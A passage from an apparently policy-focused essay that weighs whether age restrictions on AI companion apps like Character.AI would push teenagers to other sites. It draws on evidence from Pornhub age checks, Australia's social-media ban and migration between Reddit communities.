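This supports the premise that people who move can end up somewhere worse, but weakens the premise that most users will move. Whether total harm rose depends on how the harm from a smaller, more extreme community compares with that from a larger, milder one, the same trade-off as in the exposure formula. The drop in newcomers also fits the argument that a restriction protects children who have not yet started, because a separate website is harder to come across than a forum on Reddit.

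People's behaviour sometimes improves after they move. The study cites earlier research in which toxic users became less toxic after they joined healthier communities. A teenager who used to stage violent scenes on Character.AI might likewise tone them down on ChatGPT, if only because ChatGPT refuses some of them.

None of this evidence shows which users were minors. Members of both communities also had political or social reasons to follow one another, which a teenager who chats with a favourite anime character doesn't have.

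### How far the evidence applies to companions

Most people who can't open one pornography site can find something similar on another. A companion user loses a particular character and a shared history, so a teenager attached to that character may be less willing than a Pornhub user to accept a substitute. The teenager could therefore be more likely to stop, but could also try much harder to get back in.

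A VPN would probably be less useful for getting round Character.AI's restrictions than it was for Pornhub's. It evades blocks based on location, but Character.AI assesses the age of each account holder wherever its checks apply. The share of use that stays on Character.AI may therefore be lower than the 60% of hours that stayed on restricted pornography sites. The Australian ban is a closer comparison on this point, because children there mostly kept their accounts when a platform never asked for proof of age. Character.AI doesn't ask for proof either if its software has classed a minor as an adult.

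Friends matter much less on a companion app. An Australian 15-year-old who leaves Instagram loses touch with classmates who stayed, but one who leaves a chatbot usually doesn't. A ban on companions could therefore work without a tipping point, and compliance needn't unravel in the way Bursztyn and colleagues describe. This also makes it easier to switch sites, since a character on a site with 400 users can reply as quickly as one on a site with 20 million.

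Companion sites are also easy to build. Campo built his in three weeks, whereas a rival to Pornhub needs a large video library and a rival to TikTok needs millions of users. Regulators who close or restrict one companion site could soon face several new ones. Ofcom succeeded with most of the adult services it investigated, but that may be harder to repeat with companion sites, especially if the new ones are too small for anyone to notice.

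Pornhub users who switched sites mostly went to ones that had ignored the law. A teenager who leaves Character.AI, however, probably already uses ChatGPT, which is stricter about sexual role-play. Switching could therefore be less harmful for teenagers who wanted comfort or advice than it was for the Pornhub users. Teenagers who wanted romance or an uncensored story are more like those users, because the service that suits them best is likely to have weaker limits.
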